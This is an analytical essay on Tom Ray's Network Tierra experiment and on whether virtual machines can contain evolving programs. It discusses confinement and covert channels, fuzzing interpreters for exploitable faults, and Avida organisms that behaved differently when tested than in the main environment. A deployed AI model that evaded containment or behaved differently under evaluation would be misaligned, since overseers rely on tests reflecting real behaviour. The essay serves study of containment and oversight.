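Ray kept a running report of the tests, which his bibliography, *Welcome to Tom Ray's publications*, lists as a technical report covering April 1996 to November 1997. He wrote down crashes, complaints and failed remedies as they came, often before he knew the cause. The main tests were these:

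| Date | Machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15–20 May 1996 | 4, without mutation | Ran for five days, but organisms received figures about only one node |
| 27 May 1996 | 4, with mutation | Tierra crashed |
| From the week of 10 June 1996 | Local network | More than 90 per cent of migrating organisms disappeared |
| 21–27 June 1996 | 4 | Ran for a week; the dominant size never changed |
| November 1996 | Several sites, number not recorded | Ran for about four days; two users objected |
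| December 1996 | About 140 at seven sites | Organisms lost their ability to compare nodes |
| January to 14 February 1997 | About 140 at seven sites | Ended with a complaint about packet storms |
| End of August 1997 | "Full scale", number not recorded | Tierra overloaded some sites' lines |
| From 3 November 1997 | 60, all at ATR | Sensing survived for the first time |

The report is fairly good evidence that no organism escaped conspicuously, because Ray was frank about what went wrong and the organisms had a great many chances to stumble on a fault. In one local test in May 1997, thirty machines executed about 213 billion Tierran instructions in just under five days. That was about two hundred times as many as the early runs needed to produce parasites and organisms that exploited those parasites.

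It is much weaker evidence that no escape was possible. Ray describes no test designed to detect one. Nobody released an organism written to attack the interpreter, and the team measured Tierra's traffic, speed and population but, as far as Ray records, not its other effects on the host machines. An escape that neither crashed a machine nor annoyed anyone could have gone unnoticed. Shimomura had told the first workshop that only testing establishes what a system actually does, but the team mostly tested whether Tierra worked.

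### The crash of 27 May 1996

In the first test, mutation was off, so every organism was a copy of the network ancestor that Ray had just finished writing, and the interpreter executed only the instructions in that ancestor. In the second test, mutation was on, so an organism could contain any instruction in the set, including several new ones that nobody had tested. This test "quickly crashed and burned with segmentation violations", Ray wrote, and the team spent two weeks patching the faults.

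A segmentation violation occurs when a program tries to use memory in a way the operating system forbids, typically by reading or writing outside the memory it has been given. The operating system then stops the program, which in this case was Tierra. A mutant had executed an instruction, and the interpreter had run the matching routine, which did something its author had not intended.

Ray had argued that an organism can do only what he and his colleagues have written routines for. This was still strictly true on 27 May, but a routine with a mistake in it can do things that nobody intended. Mutation exposed such routines almost at once, because it produced combinations of instructions and values that a programmer would not have thought to try.

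In each crash, the operating system blocked the forbidden access, and the only damage Ray reports is that Tierra stopped. The crashes do not show that evolved code ran on a host or that any organism controlled what the interpreter did. But the operating system catches only errors that break its own rules, so a routine could have wrongly altered Tierra's own memory without causing a crash. Ray did not record which instructions failed or what memory they touched, so we cannot tell from his account whether an organism could have used one of these faults to escape.

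The instruction code was the one part of Tierra that Ray had reserved for himself. *Tom Ray's Presentation of the Status of the Instruction Sets*, from the 1996 workshop report, calls him "probably the least qualified for the job" and says he had just reread the code, found a number of bugs and "(hopefully) corrected" them. *Tierra Tutorial* (1999), by Ray and Joseph Hart, the programmer who did much of the network's debugging, states that no instruction can generate an error that would crash the virtual machine. The design aimed for this by giving failed instructions no effect, but in May 1996 at least one instruction in the network version could still crash the virtual machine.

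### Lost in transit

Once Tierra stopped crashing, most migrating organisms were lost in transit. Even on a local network, more than nine in ten disappeared. These losses selected against migration, and organisms soon evolved that reproduced only on their own node.

Charrel had listed both likely causes as problems in her report on the first network version. Tierra sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that is fast but does not guarantee delivery, and it checked for incoming messages only between the organisms' turns at the processor. Those turns had become much longer than in the original Tierra, where an organism might execute 80 instructions in a turn. A network organism of 640 bytes with five virtual processors could execute 3,200. Tierra collected only one message between turns, and the rest overflowed the host's small buffer.

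The ancestor could cross a local network but not the Pacific. Tierra used four bytes to send each one-byte instruction, so the ancestor became a 2,616-byte message, and some routes accepted no more than about 1,500 bytes. Hart tried TCP, a protocol that confirms delivery, but it slowed the system disastrously. In October 1996, he finished a version that kept UDP, packed the genomes more tightly, split the large ones into several packets, and stored each packet as it arrived.

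Meanwhile the team had introduced selection for migration. Askenazi, who had tried to take over the reserve, suggested an occasional local catastrophe, and on 14 June 1996 the team added the "apocalypse", which periodically killed every organism on a node. Only immigrants could refill the node, so a lineage that never migrated died out. Recovery was sometimes slow. After one apocalypse in July, a node went from 237 organisms to two, and immigrants kept arriving and dying out for about an hour before they refilled it.

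### How a broken freshness test multiplied the traffic

The network ancestor divided its work between two types of "cell", Ray's term for a virtual processor executing its own part of the organism's code. One type copied the genome, and the other compared nodes by dividing each node's speed by its number of organisms. For example, a node executing 9,900 instructions a second for 237 organisms provides about 42 per organism, while a node executing 4,900 for 89 organisms provides about 55, so the second node is the better destination.

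The sensing cell took these figures from the replies its own node had stored, but first checked their age. It subtracted the time on the reply from the current time and shifted the binary result right several times, which halved it and dropped any remainder each time. If the result reached zero, the organism accepted the figures. Otherwise it sent a TPing request for new ones.

Suppose the code contains seven shifts and a reply is 100 seconds old. The shifts reduce the age from 100 to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and finally 0, and the organism accepts the reply. If a mutation destroys one shift, the number stops at 1, and the organism sends a request instead. Each lost shift halves the maximum age the organism will accept, and an organism that has lost them all accepts only figures from the current second.

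Mutants of this kind raised the volume of TPing traffic by two or three orders of magnitude early in evolution, and the traffic fell again only when the organisms stopped migrating. Charrel's stored replies no longer saved traffic, because the mutants rejected them. There was also little selection pressure against sending so many TPings, because each one took the organism a single processor cycle, like any other instruction, while the network and the nodes that had to answer did the rest of the work.

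Ray had promised hard limits on what each organism could send. The team began by increasing the time a TPing took to ten cycles, so that heavy users would reproduce more slowly. It also made sending a request while an earlier reply was unread a fatal error, and kept messages that an organism addressed to its own node off the network. Later in 1996, Tierra began to query every listed node after each million instructions. The organisms no longer needed to send requests, and Ray removed the freshness test from the ancestor, though mutants could still use the TPing instruction.

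### A tar pit, hour by hour

Hart gave the name "tar pits" to a group of bugs that turned a node into a death trap for immigrants. Ray traced one case in detail during the tests of early 1997. It needed a burst of messages, a mistake in Tierra's networking code, an apocalypse and the TPing instruction, and it ran as follows:

1. Packets reached the node faster than Tierra could collect them. Ray thought that mutants making heavy use of TPing were largely responsible for such bursts.
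2. Tierra collected packets only when the operating system signalled that one had arrived. Once about 76 were waiting, the signals apparently stopped. Tierra therefore stopped collecting, which meant that the queue could never shrink and the signals could never resume. This happened about 52.26 hours into the run.
3. The node could still send. Its organisms went on living and reproducing, but every immigrant died in the queue.
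4. About thirteen minutes later, at 52.47 hours, the apocalypse killed all the organisms and filled the soup with random instructions. It left one virtual processor running so that the node could continue to report its condition. No immigrants could get in to repopulate the soup.
5. That processor began executing the random instructions. On average, one in 64 was the instruction to send a TPing, and a flood of requests went out.
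6. Each later apocalypse scrambled the soup again and reset the rate of the flood.
7. At about 75.91 hours the flood ended. The node had received nothing for roughly 24 hours, so Tierra had removed all the other nodes from its list and had nobody left to query.

At 9,900 instructions a second, the speed of one node in July 1996, this would come to well over a hundred requests a second. The nearest-address rule protected outsiders, but it also gave every request with a random address a target.

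The earlier restraints could not stop the flood. The ten-cycle penalty works by leaving heavy users with fewer offspring, so it has no effect on random code that does not reproduce. The rule against sending a request while a reply lay unread did not apply because no replies were coming in. The flood came from the designers' apocalypse, random soup and networking bug, not from anything an organism had evolved to do.

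Hart's team fixed the bug and removed the TPing instruction, since organisms could still read the figures that Tierra collected. To test the removal by itself, they did one run without the instruction but with the bug still in place. Very few nodes fell into the tar pit, and those that did sent little traffic, so removing the instruction had worked, although penalizing its use had not.

### Packet storms and overloaded lines

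On 14 February 1997, after six weeks of almost continuous tests on about 140 machines, the team received a complaint from outside the project that Tierra was causing packet storms, bursts of messages heavy enough to congest a network. Ray does not say who complained. He restricted the tests to ATR's own networks while the team looked for the cause.

TPing was only one cause of the traffic bursts. In another run, a node's outgoing traffic rose from about 2,000 bytes a second to almost 20,000 and stayed high for three hours because far more organisms were leaving. Ray suspected mutants that did nothing except migrate. These could leave each node in their first turn at the processor, before the reaper could reach them, and in effect live in the network between the machines. To test the idea, he wrote a 16-byte "bouncer" that moved to a random address, and released 400 of them on four nodes.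 The extra traffic cleared in less than ten minutes, so he concluded that bouncers probably did not explain the bursts.

Someone had also recommended TCP because it slows its sending when a network is congested. The team compared the protocols again in May and June. Within ATR, Tierra now ran about 50 per cent faster with TCP, but on the international network it ran about four times faster with UDP. The international comparison is rough, since the UDP run used 156 machines and the TCP run 98, but it suggests that using the internet more considerately would have made Tierra much slower.

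The full-scale test at the end of August revealed a more serious problem than the storms. At sites with slow connections, Tierra overloaded the lines and many packets were lost. Sites with fast connections avoided this, but Tierra accounted for as much as half of their traffic in and out. Ray called these loads "unacceptable" and concluded that the problem was Tierra's high normal level of activity, not bursts.

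Some of that normal activity came from Tierra's remedy for excessive TPing. If each of 150 nodes queries the other 149 once per million instructions, one round takes 22,350 requests. With a thousand nodes, it would take 999,000. Ray does not say how much of the August traffic was these queries and how much was migrating organisms. Either way, a reserve with the thousands of nodes he wanted would have needed a different design.

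He planned one in which organisms would use separate instructions to move within a site and between sites. All movement between sites would pass through a server that measured and limited the total. Unlike the cap on each organism that Ray had proposed in 1995, this limit would hold however many organisms there were and whatever they evolved to do. The plan had still not been implemented after more than a year of network tests.

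### The people whose computers ran Tierra

*Network Tierra FAQ* told prospective volunteers that Tierra would have "minimal impact" and that nobody would run it without choosing to download and install it. In the tests, however, Ray's team logged in to remote machines and started Tierra on them. Researchers at the participating institutions had offered machines for the 1995 workshop, and most of the same institutions took part in the later tests. Someone who worked at one of these computers had not necessarily agreed to the experiment.

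During the November 1996 test, two users wrote to ask the team to remove Tierra from their machine. The program ran at low priority, and Ray had noticed no loss of performance on his team's machines. He guessed that a load meter showing a fully occupied processor had alarmed the users. He does not say whether the team removed the program.

Before the December test, the team changed two things to make the network, in Ray's words, "more stealthy, in order to avoid annoying users". They started Tierra as a background process on each machine and logged off, instead of keeping a remote session open. They also made Tierra sleep for twenty minutes after anyone touched the keyboard or mouse.

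The criticism implied by the word "stealthy" is partly fair. Two people had objected to the program's presence, and the team responded by making it harder to notice. Ray doesn't mention notifying the other users, although the workshop had recommended telling people about the risks and letting them decide. But the sleep rule also gave users their whole processor back while they worked, which low priority alone had not done, and logging off dealt with remote sessions that kept failing at three sites. Staff at the institutions had offered the machines, and nothing in Ray's account suggests that he hid the project from them. It is doubtful that every user had agreed to the tests, though the institutions had.

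The claim that Tierra used only idle time also had an exception. In May 1997, eight of 29 machines at ATR showed a spike in Tierra's speed about every 65 minutes. The cause was a low-priority program that Erik McDermott, another ATR researcher, was running on the same machines. His program paused between rounds of calculation, and Tierra's speed roughly doubled during each pause. Between pauses, Tierra had been taking about half of the processor time that McDermott's program could otherwise have used.

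The workshop had worried that TPing figures might reveal when people were at their computers, and similar speed data did reveal a colleague's work schedule. In December, the team had collected 504,589 speed readings from the network in 48 hours. Of these, 37 per cent were zero, which meant that Tierra was asleep on that node. Ray could tell from the graphs which machines had someone at the keyboard for long periods.

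### Sensing cells, lost and kept

Ray judged the experiment by whether organisms with two types of cell could survive natural selection and then evolve more types, not by its safety. For a year, the organisms lost cell types instead.

In the November 1996 run, organisms from the middle of the run had stopped comparing nodes and were working through the list of addresses in order. By the end, they had lost the sensing cell. The settings may have contributed, because each organism could have at most sixteen processors and the copying code normally used a power of two. Keeping one processor for sensing left room for only eight copiers, so an organism without sensing could have twice as many. In December, sensing disappeared again, and the organisms that took over migrated to random addresses. Bugs had made the TPing figures unreliable in the earlier test, and Ray also suspected that conditions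 on many nodes changed too erratically for the ancestor's method to predict.

In early November 1997, Hart found another reason the sensing cells had not survived prolonged evolution. Each organism should have started reading the list of nodes at a random place, but a bug made them all start at the beginning. An ancestor examined only about fifteen nodes, so the whole population was comparing roughly the same fifteen, even on a network of 150. After Hart fixed this and a few other bugs, the team started a new test on 3 November, and the sensing cells survived prolonged evolution for the first time.

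The journalist Blakeslee wrote in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* that the organisms in this test roamed 150 computers around the world. Ray reported that the test ran on sixty machines within ATR. Ray is more likely to be right, because he ran the test and had just found the traffic between sites unacceptable. If so, the project's main scientific success came on a single institution's network, without the traffic that had made the international tests a problem.

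In a second run, begun on 11 November, a gene that controlled tissue growth duplicated, and the copying and sensing cells each used one copy. Biologists regard duplication followed by divergence as an important source of complexity. Ray warned that by the next day evolution might have proved the story "to be nonsense". Blakeslee soon reported three duplications and slight differences between the copies.

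Accounts of the final result conflict. In his 2000 retrospective, Ray reported that the sensing tissue had split into two, raising the number of cell types from two to three. In *WebAL Comes of Age*, a 2016 review of artificial life on the web, Taylor, Auerbach and colleagues concluded that the project "ultimately failed" to increase the number of cell types. Ray's claim is more specific, but it depends on interpretation. He counted processors as different types if they executed different sets of instructions, acknowledged that such differences could be trivial, and could automate only part of the analysis. The review does not discuss the reported third type. At best, the organisms gained one cell type, which Ray called a "first indication" of the increase he was looking for.

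### How the project ended

Ray never seems to have announced an end to Network Tierra. In July 1999, he and Hart wrote that they had not released it because bandwidth was limited, which they called the project's greatest technical problem, and because they still needed a way to control who entered the network. The first workshop had discussed fake nodes four years earlier. Ray and Hart hoped that broadband would soon help and planned a release by the summer of 2000.

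They missed that date, but in 2002 Standish wrote that the team still hoped to produce a network version in which complexity kept growing. According to *Welcome to the Tierra home page*, version 6.02 was released to the public on 26 March 2004 in "net and non-net" forms. *How to Get Tierra by ftp* offered the source code and ready-made programs for Linux and Windows. Anyone could now run the software across a network, but there is no sign that the thousands of volunteers Ray had hoped for ever did, or that a permanent reserve was created.

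In Ray's bibliography, the last research papers on Network Tierra's evolving cell types date from 2000 to 2003. By 2004 he was publishing on simulated snake-like robots, and he later turned to psychedelic drugs and the mind. A 2021 profile in Grow by Ginkgo, based on an interview with Ray, attributes the network's failure to organisms that reproduced so fast that the bandwidth became "crushingly expensive".

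## Can a virtual machine rule out escape?

A virtual machine rules out escape only if its routines do exactly what their author intended. Ray did not state this condition. He explained why organisms were data and why the interpreter never changed, but neither point shows that the interpreter had no mistakes. Computer scientists had been studying how to run untrusted programs since the early 1970s, and their work makes this gap in his argument easier to see.

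### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson considered a customer who wants to use someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson thought people already knew well enough how to stop a program from reading or changing what it shouldn't. Leaks were harder to prevent, because a program can misuse things it legitimately needs.

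A program that calculates tax returns, for example, could save the customer's income in a file that the program's owner reads later, or hide a few digits of it in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same computer could read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody designed it to carry information.

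The simplest way to prevent leaks is to forbid the program to call any other program. This is impractical because even ordinary requests for memory and processor time go through the supervisor, the core of the operating system. Lampson proposed instead that anything a confined program calls must itself be either confined or trusted. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted, which requires its developers to list and block every channel through which information might leak. Lampson thought they could do this, but doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

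Tierra fits this scheme closely. The organism is the confined program, and it can call only the interpreter, which acts as the supervisor. Containment therefore depends on whether the interpreter is trustworthy. Ray trusted it because it does not evolve, but that also means any bug in it remains, and each new generation of organisms has another chance to trigger it.

Lampson's analysis also casts doubt on the 1995 workshop's best idea for catching planted organisms, which was to watch for messages carrying results back to the intruder. An organism can write in its own block of memory, so it could store a result in an unused stretch of its code. It could then migrate in the usual way until a copy reached the intruder's fake node, and the message carrying the result would look like any other migration.

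### The conditions for a virtual machine

In 1974, Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out when a computer can safely run a virtual machine, an imitation of itself. They required programs in the virtual machine to behave as they would on the real computer and run almost as fast, while a program called the virtual machine monitor kept complete control of memory and other resources.

To achieve that speed, the real processor must execute most of the programs' instructions directly, but some are too dangerous to run this way. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction sensitive if, for example, it could change how much memory a program may use. They called it privileged if, when an ordinary program tries to use it, the processor transfers control to the monitor instead of executing it. *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*, a short piece by a teacher of operating systems,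 reduces their theorem to the rule that all sensitive instructions must be privileged.

When a program inside a virtual machine tries to extend its memory into its neighbor's, the monitor can block the attempt only if the instruction is privileged. The processor passes privileged instructions to the monitor but carries out others directly. The PDP-10, a computer of the period, failed the test because it had a sensitive instruction that was not privileged.

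Popek and Goldberg did not count interpreters like Tierra's as virtual machines, because an interpreter handles every instruction in software and is therefore slow. Handling every instruction in software helps containment, because no sensitive instruction can bypass the interpreter. In this respect, Ray's design was stronger than faster virtual machines.

The theorem does not establish Ray's conclusion, though. It shows that a monitor with complete control is possible, but its proof assumes that the monitor's routines work correctly. Popek and Goldberg also left input and output devices out of their model for simplicity, so the theorem does not cover the internet connection that was Network Tierra's main addition to the original program.

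### Invented computers and imitated ones

A virtual machine that imitates a real PC must reproduce the display card, disk controller and network card that the operating system inside it relies on, and each must respond as the real hardware would, even in odd cases. Ray didn't have to match real hardware, so he chose every Tierran operation himself and could leave out anything that looked dangerous. For example, none of the original Tierra's instructions could open a file.

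This is an advantage because many of the faults that security researchers have found in virtual machines were in the imitation devices. *On virtualisation* (Ormandy, 2007) summarized a study of ways to break out of virtual machines. Tavis Ormandy, a member of Google's security team, found several, most of which relied on flaws in imitation hardware. He wrote that people sometimes thought of virtual machines as impenetrable, but that they were usually "just another layer of software between you and the attacker". SC Media, a security news outlet, noted that many of the flaws also affected other virtual machine products.

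Henderson's *Selective Dynamic Analysis of Virtualized Whole-System Guest Environments* describes VDF, a tool that automates the search for bugs in virtual devices. VDF sent mutated sequences of reads and writes to eighteen such devices in QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers. The tool produced 1,014 test cases that made a device crash or hang, revealing bugs in six of the eighteen. More than 80 per cent of the failures appeared within the first day of testing.

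Tierra did not emulate real devices, so neither study is direct evidence against it. But the network version gave organisms something similar, a set of instructions whose routines exchanged messages with other machines. A small interpreter has fewer places for mistakes than an emulated PC and is easier to check by reading, but it can still contain them, as the crashes of 1996 showed.

Ormandy advised administrators to plan for failure by switching off emulated devices they did not need and running the virtual machine under an account with few privileges, so that an attacker who broke out would gain little. Ray described a different precaution, running Tierra at low priority, which limits a program's share of the processor but not which files it can open. A compromised interpreter could still have done anything its user account permitted.

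### How data can become code

On a node, the interpreter's routines are native code, and the organism supplies many of the numbers they work on. If the programmer forgot to check that a position lies inside the soup before a routine stores a value there, an organism that specifies a position beyond the end will alter some other part of Tierra's memory.

If a fault lets an organism's value overwrite part of a program's memory, the result would usually be nonsense or a crash. But that memory also contains records of what the processor should do next. If the value overwrites one of those, the processor may jump to the wrong place and execute whatever bytes are there. Those could be the organism's own bytes, which would then run unchanged as native code. Bytes are "only data" as long as the programs that handle them treat them as data, and a fault in one of those programs can cause them to be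 executed instead.

Ray's comparison with e-mail has the same weakness. Well before he made it, the Internet Worm of 1988, also known as the Morris worm, had spread partly through sendmail, the program many Unix computers used to deliver mail. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, worked out the worm's methods from reconstructions of its code. Sendmail had a debugging mode in which it accepted commands in place of a recipient's address and ran them. Testers found this useful, and many sites left the mode available. According to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, an analysis from MIT, several people had reported the risky default to the developers at Berkeley, but the next release still had it.

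The worm also attacked finger, a service that answered requests for information about a computer's users. The program set aside a fixed amount of memory for each request but did not check that the request fit. The worm sent one that was too long, and the excess overwrote some of the program's own records. On VAX computers, the processor then executed part of the request as native code. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) explains that the same request only crashed the program on Sun workstations, because it contained no code written for them.

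The worm reached thousands of computers and disrupted internet connections for days. A mail program, Sendmail, had therefore already misbehaved on receiving a message when Ray wrote that messages cause no problems because they are just data and the mail program is well behaved. Sendmail was unsafe even though it did not evolve. Spafford considered it fundamentally flawed because it was "too complex and difficult to understand".

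Ray's comparison partly holds. The failure on Sun computers supports his remark that a Macintosh program does nothing on an IBM PC, although Spafford thought a programmer could have written a working Sun version within hours. More importantly, the worm's author knew about the faults and prepared the input to exploit them, whereas a mutant that disrupted Tierra's interpreter would have done so by accident.

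### The odds of an accidental escape

An illustrative calculation shows how large that difference can be. Suppose that the interpreter has a fault, and that an organism can use it to take over the host only by presenting 20 bytes with exactly the right values. The figure of 20 is an assumption, since nobody has identified such a fault in Tierra. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance that one random trial succeeds is:

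256⁻²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹

Now suppose that 150 machines, about as many as Network Tierra ever used, each make 10,000 trials a second for a year. This is generous to the organisms. One node in July 1996 executed about 9,900 instructions a second, so nearly every instruction would have to count as a fresh attempt. There are about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, which gives:

150 × 10,000 × 3.2 × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹³ trials

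Multiplying the two results gives about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ expected successes. Running the experiment for about 14 billion years, the age of the universe, would raise this only to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

The answer depends heavily on the number of exact bytes:

| Exact bytes needed | Expected successes in one year |
|---|---|
| 4 | About 11,000 |
| 6 | About 0.2 |
| 8 | About 0.000003 |
| 20 | About 3 × 10⁻³⁵ |

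At four bytes, the organisms would succeed more than once an hour. Crashing a program often takes even less precision, because many wrong values will do it. Mutants could therefore crash Tierra almost at once and still have practically no chance of taking over a host.

The calculation treats all byte values as equally likely, but an organism's code in the original Tierra could contain only 32 of the 256 possible values, one for each instruction. If the 20 required bytes were all among those 32, the expected number of successes would rise to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. If even one were not among the 32, the code could never contain the sequence, though an organism might still build it from numbers in its registers. Many different sequences might also work, and a trillion of them would raise the original estimate to about 3 × 10⁻²³.

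Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that partial progress gives no reproductive advantage, so an organism with 19 of the 20 bytes right reproduces no better than one with none. The second is that a crash kills the mutant, so a near miss that crashes the interpreter leaves no descendants to improve on it. In 1996, a crash stopped the whole Tierra program on the node, which also removed the mutant's relatives there.

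Both assumptions are plausible for an attack on the host, since a half-finished attack gives an organism no extra memory or processor time in the soup. They are much less plausible for a fault whose effects stay inside Tierra. If a mistake in a routine allowed an organism to avoid the reaper, the first mutant to exploit it would have more offspring, and selection could then improve the method. Organisms might therefore have evolved to break Tierra's internal rules without coming any closer to controlling a host.

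The calculation also leaves out lesser kinds of escape. If a bug had made Tierra skip the nearest-address rule, an organism could have sent a message to an outside computer without producing a specific sequence of bytes, because nearly any 32-bit number can serve as an address. This would have been an escape even though the bytes would have done nothing on arrival, but a much less serious one than the self-spreading worm that people feared.

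Ray argues in *The Virtual Computer* that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve. This view is untested, but it also counts against such a worm. If a fault did cause a processor to execute an organism's bytes as native code, they would almost certainly be gibberish. To spread, they would also have to copy themselves, find another computer and get into it, all without the interpreter's help. By comparison, the human-written Internet Worm used a 99-line program just to establish itself on a new machine.

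### Searches that reward partial progress

The odds are far better if partial matches count. Suppose a search can detect when the first byte is right, keep it, and move on to the second. Each byte takes 256 random guesses on average, so all 20 take about 5,120. At 10,000 guesses a second, one machine would finish in about half a second.

Programmers build searches like this to find faults in software. A fuzzer tests a program by giving it mutated inputs and watching for failures. AFL, one of the best known, also records which parts of the program each input causes to run. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the fuzzer keeps any mutated input that produces a new transition inside the program, even if the program rejects that input, and uses it to generate later ones.

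*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes how well this can work. The experimenter gave AFL a program that reads JPEG images and a text file containing only the word "hello". The program rejected the file, and blind mutation had practically no chance of turning it into an image. But changing the first byte to the value that begins every JPEG sent the program down a slightly different path, so AFL kept that mutant and moved on to the next byte. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, AFL produced a valid image, blank and three pixels wide. Gutmann (2016) was similarly surprised when AFL started from one kind of encryption key file and evolved a file in a completely different format.

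The same demonstration shows that this method fails when a program compares a long password all at once and reports only whether the whole password is right. No partial guess produces a new internal path, so the fuzzer can only guess at random. The 20 bytes in the estimate above are a check of this kind. An interpreter's safety from evolutionary search therefore depends on whether reaching its faults takes a single improbable step or a series of easy ones.

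Interpreters have faults of the second kind too. In *IFuzzer*, Veggalam, Rawat and colleagues (2016) evolved JavaScript programs to find bugs in Firefox's JavaScript interpreter. They began with a random selection from about 3,000 test programs, then exchanged and replaced fragments of code. Programs gained points for complicated structure and for causing warnings, errors and crashes, and lost points for excessive length. In a month, the search found 40 bugs in an older version of the interpreter, 12 of which an automatic tool classified as exploitable. It also found 17 bugs in the then-current version, including four security bugs.

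The search seems to have built on earlier results, since bugs appeared after an average of 35 to 40 generations in the older interpreter and 90 to 95 in the newer one. Veggalam and colleagues observed that the programs that triggered bugs had evolved over many generations from the original tests.

Tierra's reaper kills organisms sooner if they make errors, whereas in *IFuzzer* an error improved a program's chances of having offspring. Ray was not trying to find weaknesses in his interpreter, and his rules created little selection pressure to find them.

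In another respect, however, Tierra would have made a rather good fuzzer. *Token-Level Fuzzing* (2023) explains that common fuzzers do badly on JavaScript interpreters because most of their mutations produce grammatical errors, which the interpreter rejects before its deeper code runs. The paper's fuzzer mutates whole words and symbols of the language instead, and it found 29 unknown bugs in four major JavaScript interpreters, some severe enough to let an attacker run code on another person's computer. Ray had similarly designed Tierran, though for a different purpose, so that a mutation usually turns one meaningful instruction into another. Mutant organisms therefore do not fail at the first check but execute unusual combinations of valid instructions, which may be why the crashes came so soon after the team switched mutation on.

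The experiments show that evolution can find dangerous faults in an interpreter, but they do not show it escaping through one by itself. A fuzzer normally stops at a crash or an error report, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could use the fault to take control of the machine.

### The barrier and the searcher

Tierra's safety could have come from its barrier or from the weakness of the process that produced attempts to get through it. The barrier is the interpreter and whatever else stands between an organism and the host. A barrier without faults stops every attempt, but even a poor one can last for years if the attempts are random and near misses are not rewarded.

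Ray argued that the virtual machine prevents escape. The estimate above concerns how likely blind mutation is to find a hole in the interpreter, assuming one exists. The absence of reported escapes does not show whether the interpreter was sound or blind mutation failed to find its flaws, because both would probably have produced the same record. To find out, Ray's team would have needed to attack the interpreter with a stronger searcher, such as a programmer writing hostile organisms or a fuzzer that rewarded partial progress.

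Developers of JavaScript interpreters routinely test them with fuzzers. Rewarding inputs that reach new code remains the dominant way to guide these fuzzers, according to *From Coverage to Causes* (2025). The fuzzers are also getting stronger. *CovRL* (2024), for example, describes one that replaces random mutation with a language model, which can use what it has learned about JavaScript's structure to propose changes.

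The barriers have also improved. *Weaver* (2026) describes a fuzzer that reached up to 9.4 per cent more branches in JavaScript interpreters than the tool it was built on. Yet neither it nor any of its competitors found a new bug in a three-day comparison, and an earlier two-week comparison by other researchers had also found none. Because these searches were designed to find bugs, their results are much better evidence that the interpreters are sound than a lack of recorded escapes through blind mutation, though they do not prove that the interpreters are free of faults. *HYPER-CUBE* (2020) notes that few research projects had tried fuzzing virtual machines that imitate hardware, and describes Henderson's AFL-based tool as the state of the art before its own.

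The distinction matters even for Tierra because of Ray's plans for the reserve. In a closed experiment, only mutation could produce the bytes needed for a takeover, and the odds were probably negligible. But anyone could have set up a fake node in an open reserve and sent in a handwritten organism. A programmer who had found a fault by studying Tierra's published code could have written the required 20 bytes directly instead of guessing them at odds of one in 10⁴⁸.

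## How did other digital evolution experiments contain their organisms?

Avida and several later experiments kept Ray's use of a simulated computer, usually for reasons other than safety. Other researchers wanted speed, so they evolved native code and contained it in other ways. Ray's argument reappeared almost unchanged in 2026, in an experiment where a language model wrote the competing programs.

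### Separate memory in Avida

Avida, a widely used successor to Tierra, also runs self-copying programs in an invented language on a simulated processor. Ofria and Wilke (2004) present it in *Avida* as a research tool that gives experimenters detailed control over settings and many ways to measure results. A run typically starts with a handwritten organism, 50 instructions long in one set of experiments, that reproduces much as the ancestor organism in Tierra does.

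In Tierra, an organism could execute a neighbor's instructions, and the parasites depended on this. Avida gives each organism private memory, which protects the organisms from one another. Without any memory protection, one broken organism can overwrite parts of hundreds of others before it dies, and the damage can eventually drive the population extinct. Private memory does not protect the host computer, however, whose safety still depends on the interpreter.

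The organisms were still hard to predict. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes Avida organisms that doubled their own length. The copying loop normally copies one instruction and then checks whether it was the last. A mutation added a second copy instruction, so the loop checked only after every two copies. In an organism with 51 instructions, the loop checks after 50 copies and again after 52, so it misses the end. It then starts copying from the beginning again and stops after 102 copies, having made two complete genomes. Like the Tierra organisms that requested twice the memory they needed, these organisms took only legal steps.

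### Playing dead in the test environment

Avida gives its organisms numbers and rewards them with extra processor time for performing calculations on those numbers, so organisms that do the calculations replicate faster. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, was studying how organisms evolve to tolerate high mutation rates, and he wanted to prevent them from succeeding by replicating faster instead. His system paused after every mutation, tested the mutant in a separate environment, and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

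Replication rates stayed constant at first, then rose anyway. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. In the main environment, where the numbers were different, the organisms performed the tasks and replicated quickly.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of numbers as the main environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. If ten such mutants arose independently, the test had a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching all ten. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so exact copies of a survivor were not tested. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism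 that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

The test had created the selection pressure by removing mutants that replicated quickly under test conditions and leaving those that replicated quickly only elsewhere. Any mutation that made an organism behave differently in the two environments could therefore be an advantage, without any intention to deceive.

None of this was an escape, because the organisms used instructions that Avida's designers had provided, the interpreter carried them out correctly, and no evolved code acted on the host. Ofria had wrongly assumed that organisms would behave the same way outside the test as they did in it.

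Ray's argument does not need that assumption, because the interpreter limits every organism in the same way, whether or not it has been tested. His plan to domesticate organisms relies on it more. If breeders had repeatedly discarded organisms that misbehaved in quarantine and then translated the rest into native code, they could have selected for organisms that misbehaved only after release.

### Spafford's objection to experiments with viruses

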